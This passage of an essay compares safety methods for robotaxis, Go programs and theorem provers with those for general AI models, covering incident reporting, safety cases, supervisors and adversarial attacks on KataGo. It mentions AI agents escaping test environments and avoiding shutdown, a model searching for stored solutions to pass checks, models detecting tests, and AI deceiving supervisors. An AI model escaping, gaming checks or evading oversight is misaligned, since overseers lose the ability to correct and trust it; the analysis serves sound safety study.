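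This is slow compared with the eight days that Arizona took to suspend Uber and the 22 days that California took to suspend Cruise. The comparison is partly unfair, because those crashes killed or badly injured someone and the AI Office's powers were only weeks old. But a regulator can stop a robotaxi company during an investigation because the company needs a permit to use public roads. A developer can test a model on its own computers without asking anyone, and that difference will remain as the AI Office's powers become established.

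Slow investigations are also a bigger problem for general models. If a new model arrives every few months, regulators may still be studying the last one's failures when the next one fails in different ways. The incidents took place in the summer, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, before the AI Office's requests became public. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and general models can improve a lot in that time. None had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad 20 months before December 2026.

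### If specialised systems build on general models

The mixed case creates a different problem, because one flaw could appear in many machines at once. Google's Gemini models already contribute to both Waymo's cars and Google's robots. Further training might remove a flaw inherited from such a model, or leave it in both the cars and the robots.

An example shows why shared flaws matter for warnings. Suppose that a thousand robots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the fleet will average one a day, and a day with ten or more should come only about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose instead that all the robots share a flaw, which some rare condition triggers on one day in a thousand. The average is still one failure a day, but all thousand robots fail together, and the fleet has a 37% chance of running for a thousand days without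 any failure.

Independent faults therefore produce a steady supply of small warnings, whereas a shared flaw may produce years without incident and then a disaster. Real fleets are somewhere in between. On a single day in May, for example, seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if each car's mistakes were independent. But investigators should find a shared flaw easier to recognise when many machines fail alike, and a developer can fix them all with one update.

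Failures of narrow systems can warn us about general AI only if investigators know which model the system used and what it did, and in war they may not. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

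Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. Each of these statements could be true. AI may have had little to do with the strike if an analyst relied on an old photograph. But it may have contributed a great deal, even though a person approved the strike, if Maven put the school on a list and the officers checking it had only seconds for each target.

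*Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that about 80,000 US personnel use Maven, and reports that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of an earlier tenfold gain from vision models. At that speed, a person's approval may not be much of a check. Nobody outside the military can tell whether that was true at Minab, because the evidence is secret. The Tempe investigators had a log of what Uber's software did, down to fractions of a second. Without anything similar for Minab, people will probably blame whichever participant they already distrusted. The strike was horrifying and visible worldwide, but it has not yet worked as a warning about any particular system.

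### Would people act on a warning?

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response. Its best evidence is COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Governments could have prepared for the next pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning the air in buildings, but they have done surprisingly little of this. The essay adds that a disaster involving AI could even speed up AI development, because governments might, for example, want more AI to defend against the next cyberattack or pandemic.

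Warnings may also do little to change the minds of people who doubt the danger. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study that brought together people who disagreed about the risks of AI. The finding that would have brought the two sides closest together was an evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The essay presents this as disappointing, but a tenfold increase means the sceptics would treat the finding as strong evidence. Someone who started at 5% and gave it the same weight would end up at about 35%. A single warning isn't enough to convince people who start from a very low estimate, though two or three might be.

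*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns against waiting for an event to persuade everyone. Its author was alarmed when ChatGPT appeared, but had already spent years thinking about what a talking computer would mean. The author argues that several warnings have already been wasted because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening.

Regulators have responded to accidents better than these arguments suggest. They took Uber and Cruise off the road within weeks of accidents, and in 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways soon after its cars drove into roadworks near Burlingame. Older accidents have changed whole industries. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A bill to tighten drug regulation had been stuck in Congress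 since 1933, so legislators already had a draft they could strengthen and pass.

In these cases the cause was fairly clear, and somebody already had the power or the plan to respond. Both were less true of COVID-19, since scientists still dispute its origin and no single agency could impose the remedies. AI agents are somewhere in between. The companies know what their agents did, and Europe has a law that might apply. But if the Commission decides that the research exemption covers the tests, the regulator could act on the next escape only if legislators had already closed that gap.

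## Which safety lessons carry over from narrow systems to general ones?

The methods that made driverless cars safer carry over to general models better than the kind of evidence used to show the cars are safe. A developer can write a safety case or report incidents for almost any system. But people can trust Waymo's cars largely because the cars keep to certain streets and have driven hundreds of millions of miles on them, and general models have no comparable limits or track record. In Go, an attacker that loses to amateurs can reliably beat a program far stronger than any human, so strong performance doesn't rule out weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

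### Operating limits and staged release

A robotaxi company starts with a narrow operational design domain and widens it as evidence builds up. This keeps the cars away from hazards that engineers haven't dealt with yet, and a small release limits the harm from hazards nobody thought of. The company can also narrow the domain again, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

Waymo decides whether a system is ready by combining several kinds of measurement with expert judgement. Some problems appear only when the car drives without human supervision, so a cautious first release also provides evidence about readiness.

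Staged release works fairly well for general models. A developer can give a new model to a few hundred testers before everyone else, and hold back riskier tools such as access to a company's servers. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it. But nobody can recall an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash once people have downloaded it.

Operating limits carry over less well. Software can keep a car inside a boundary on a map because the car can measure its position. A general model often has to infer from text whether a request is within its limits, and people can change the text. GPT-6 Astra refused to drive a real Corolla until researchers reworded its instructions.

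Developers can recover some of the benefit by building a narrow product around a general model. A product that can only read one company's invoices and fill in one form has something like an operating domain, even if the model inside it could do other things elsewhere.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The builder states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that it is safer than human drivers on certain streets, and a smaller one might be that it detects pedestrians at night. Critics can then identify the exact step they doubt.

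UL 4600 applies this method to driverless vehicles, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes its extension to lorries. The standard requires a safety argument that covers risk analysis, testing and much else, but UL notes that it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. According to the scope statement in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and designers are expected to add whatever is relevant to their own operational design domain. Companies audit themselves and also need an independent assessment, although the assessor can be an employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

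The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added requirements for how a vehicle should behave after an incident. Less than seven months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian by pulling over after a crash. The standard covered the right subject, but it is voluntary, and even a company that follows it can get this behavior wrong.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it.

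Researchers are now adapting safety cases to general models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on safety work for both narrow and general systems, citing Koopman's guide to UL 4600 and a 2024 template for an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it can't cause some particular harm, such as a serious cyberattack.

Inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it can't do serious harm, are relatively simple but can quickly become outdated. A safety case that relied on GPT-5.5's poor control of robot arms would have been useless for GPT-6 Astra. Engineers in older industries such as power generation already maintain safety cases throughout a system's life, and general models need this even more.

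The form of the argument therefore carries over well, but the words "for a stated use" are hard to apply to a general model, which has many uses where a taxi has one. The developer must either write a separate case for each product or make a narrower claim about the model, for example that it won't help anyone build a biological weapon. The narrower claim is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

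### Incident reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports let outsiders compare the cars with human drivers, as Teoh and colleagues did, and help the regulator notice when the same fault recurs across a fleet. Cruise was fined for leaving out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, which shows that companies can be penalized for incomplete reports.

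Crash reports miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's driving around school buses because of a media report, and its notice lists no crashes or injuries. At the time, about 2,000 cars with the system were driving roughly two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Legislators have begun to write similar rules for general models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days,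 depending on the harm.

California's definition has much the same gap as the crash order. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent left its test environment and broke into another company's system without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

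Aviation has a good model for incident reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, so investigators can learn from a dangerous approach that ended in a normal landing. A similar system for AI would be fairly easy to set up. Making sure developers notice the incidents would be harder, because a flaw in software that a model wrote for a customer may stay hidden for months, while a car crash is obvious right away.

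### Checking each action

Waymo's separate checking layer can block a path that the main driving system proposes, and Lean's kernel can reject a proof no matter what produced it. Both checks happen before anyone relies on the output, and both are easier than the original task. For example, detecting that a path would hit a wall takes much less skill than driving across a city.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose a driving system proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions. But if the checker can't detect half of the driving system's mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same data, a dangerous path gets through about once in 20,000 decisions, which is only half as often as with no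 checker.

Checking a system's output with a separate program also works for general models when the output has a clear test. A program can check that an agent hasn't spent more than its budget or opened a forbidden file. For most office work, such as advising a patient or negotiating a contract, no comparable rule exists, and the checker has to understand nearly as much as the model it is checking. The obvious choice is another general model, but it may have learned the same mistakes.

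### Inattentive supervisors

The operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash was streaming television on her phone. Psychologists had known for 70 years that people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Better machines make the supervisor's job harder. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A person who supervised an equally safe car for 15,000 miles a year would see one about every 100 years, and nobody stays alert for that long. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators also lose the skills they need in an emergency because the machine does all the routine work.

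One remedy is to have the machine ask for help, as Waymo's cars do, so that nobody has to watch continuously. The supervisor can then concentrate on one question, but depends on the machine to ask it at the right time. Even when it does, the supervisor can still answer wrongly, as an assistant did when telling a Waymo in Austin that a school bus wasn't loading when it was.

This lesson applies fully to general models. Suppose someone approves 200 of an AI agent's commands a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful command will appear about every 50 working days, by which time clicking "approve" will be a habit. Supervising an agent is also harder than supervising a car. Anyone looking through the windscreen in Tempe could have recognised the danger, but even an attentive person may miss a subtle flaw in a long program.

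A general model doesn't get bored, so it could take over some of the monitoring, but it can still rely too much on the system it monitors. In Anthropic's robot tests, some older models accepted a trained controller's bad proposals about as often as its good ones.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself, and it is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of them. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't inspect the numbers inside it.

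The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

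They trained a new attacker against the repaired version. It lured KataGo into making a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The trick also worked on KataGo without the new rule:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
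|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search helped but was not a practical defence.

The attacker played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

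A more recent match shows how large that advantage is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in ordinary play (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). In the deciding game he was given two extra stones and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

### The defences that failed

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

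In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo against an attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they used a different type of network. KataGo's network built up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings, so they trained a Go program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

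Each defended program still lost many games to attackers trained specifically against it:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
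| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games without using rings, by getting it to give away two stones. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already met. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defender had learned something useful, but not how to defend against the rings in these attacks in general. People find these rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

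In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks for training took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training a program on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it secure.

The KataGo project switched its main training to transformers in August 2026 and describes them as stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the weakness. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders against each other improved resistance to attacks not used in training. This is encouraging, but the Go defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against the finished program.

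### Average skill and the worst case

A system can perform well on average in the situations it normally meets and still fail in rare ones that someone deliberately looks for. A game-playing program that misjudges one position in a million can beat every ordinary opponent for years, but an attacker who finds that position can steer towards it in every game.

A robotaxi's average performance reflects most of the danger it poses, because children and cyclists aren't trying to confuse it. The worst case matters more for a general model with millions of users, because some of them will look for ways around its safeguards, and any one of them can publish a method that works. An AI trying to deceive its supervisors would also look for the cases they judge badly.

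Reliability should have been easy to achieve in Go, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and KataGo was already far better than people. If simple defences fail there, developers shouldn't expect a more capable general model to become reliable in the worst case without work aimed at worst-case reliability.

One good reason for caution about this conclusion is that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that mostly plays copies of itself may never explore strange strategies. General models learn from far more varied material, so they might have different weaknesses, but there is no reason to think they have none.

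### A perfect check of the wrong statement

Theorem proving shows a different way a very reliable system can fail. Moalla and colleagues ran their h1 system on research conjectures that people had translated into Lean. One was the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says roughly that any smooth four-dimensional shape that resembles a sphere in a certain loose sense must be a sphere. h1 disproved the Lean version with a short proof.

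The proof was correct, but the Lean statement misstated the conjecture. Mathematicians take for granted that any two different points in such a shape have surroundings that don't overlap, which is called the Hausdorff condition. The Lean version left this condition out, so it also covered shapes that break it, such as a sphere with one point doubled. Some of these shapes are counterexamples to the Lean statement, but the disproof had no bearing on the real conjecture.

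Moalla and colleagues found other mistakes of this kind. One problem was to find the smallest triangle among a set of points, but its Lean version allowed negative areas. In some others, the prover could fill in the answer, so it could make the claim trivially true by restating the question as its answer.

People noticed these errors partly because a short disproof of a famous conjecture is surprising. A mistake that made a statement slightly too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because the result would look like an ordinary success. That is why experts had to read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though a computer had checked the proof.

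The lesson applies directly to general models and matters more for them. Developers often train models to pass automatic tests, and a capable model may find a way to pass that nobody intended. h1's model at times searched its computer for a stored solution instead of proving the theorem, so the researchers told it in its instructions that none existed. Lean would still have rejected a false proof, but most tests of a general model's work are much easier to cheat on. People also can't specify everything they want from an assistant as exactly as they can state a theorem.

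### Where the transfer fails

The strongest evidence that driverless cars are safe depends on counting miles. The RAND calculation works because a mile is roughly comparable whether software or a person is driving, and because future miles on the same streets will resemble past ones. A general model has no such unit, so a million requests for recipes provide no evidence about how it will behave when it controls a company's servers.

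Even a very large number of uses may include few in which a model could cause serious harm. Suppose that a model has answered 100 million requests without causing serious harm, but only one in a million gave it an opportunity to do so. With no failures in about 100 opportunities, we can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 3% of such cases. Many of the worst failures also have no human baseline. For example, nobody has measured how often office workers try to escape supervision.

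The lack of a fixed operating domain makes this worse. Waymo can add Denver and collect evidence there, while users of a general model can start a new kind of work the day the model comes out. Hospitals, banks and carmakers may also use the same model, so each industry's regulator might see a few incidents that look unrelated, and only the developer could connect them.

A general model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Narrow systems can do this too, but usually because someone designed them to. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A general model can work out from context that it is being tested, without being programmed to do so. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said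 during safety tests that it thought it was being tested.

Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. Developers can similarly monitor a general model's real work, or make tests harder to distinguish from that work. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late for the most serious ones. A more capable model will also probably be better at detecting small differences between tests and real work.

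### How the order changes the time available

If specialised systems come first, institutions get the most time to learn. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, NHTSA ordered crash reports in 2021, and UL 4600 reached its third edition in 2023. Over another decade, regulators could learn to collect reports of near misses and challenge weak safety cases, which would be useful skills for general AI. However, regulators used to judging cars by their mileage might ask for an equally simple number for general models, and a developer could easily supply one that meant very little.

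If general AI comes first, there will be little time to carry lessons over from narrow systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, while the first and third editions of UL 4600 were three years apart. People would have to learn mainly from the failures of general models. Those lessons would fit better than lessons from cars, but each would come from a system already in wide use. General models could speed up some of the work, since h1 found errors in statements that people had published, but someone independent would still need to check the models' safety work.

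Safety lessons would carry over best in the mixed order, because a robot or car would contain a close relative of the general models that people are worried about. If a car with a Gemini-trained component misread a police officer's signals, investigators could learn something about that component and perhaps about Gemini. They could only do this if the car's log recorded what the component had passed to the rest of the software. Crash-reporting rules could require such a record. The robotaxi company would also have to reopen its safety case whenever it adopted a new version of the general model, even if nothing else in the car had changed.
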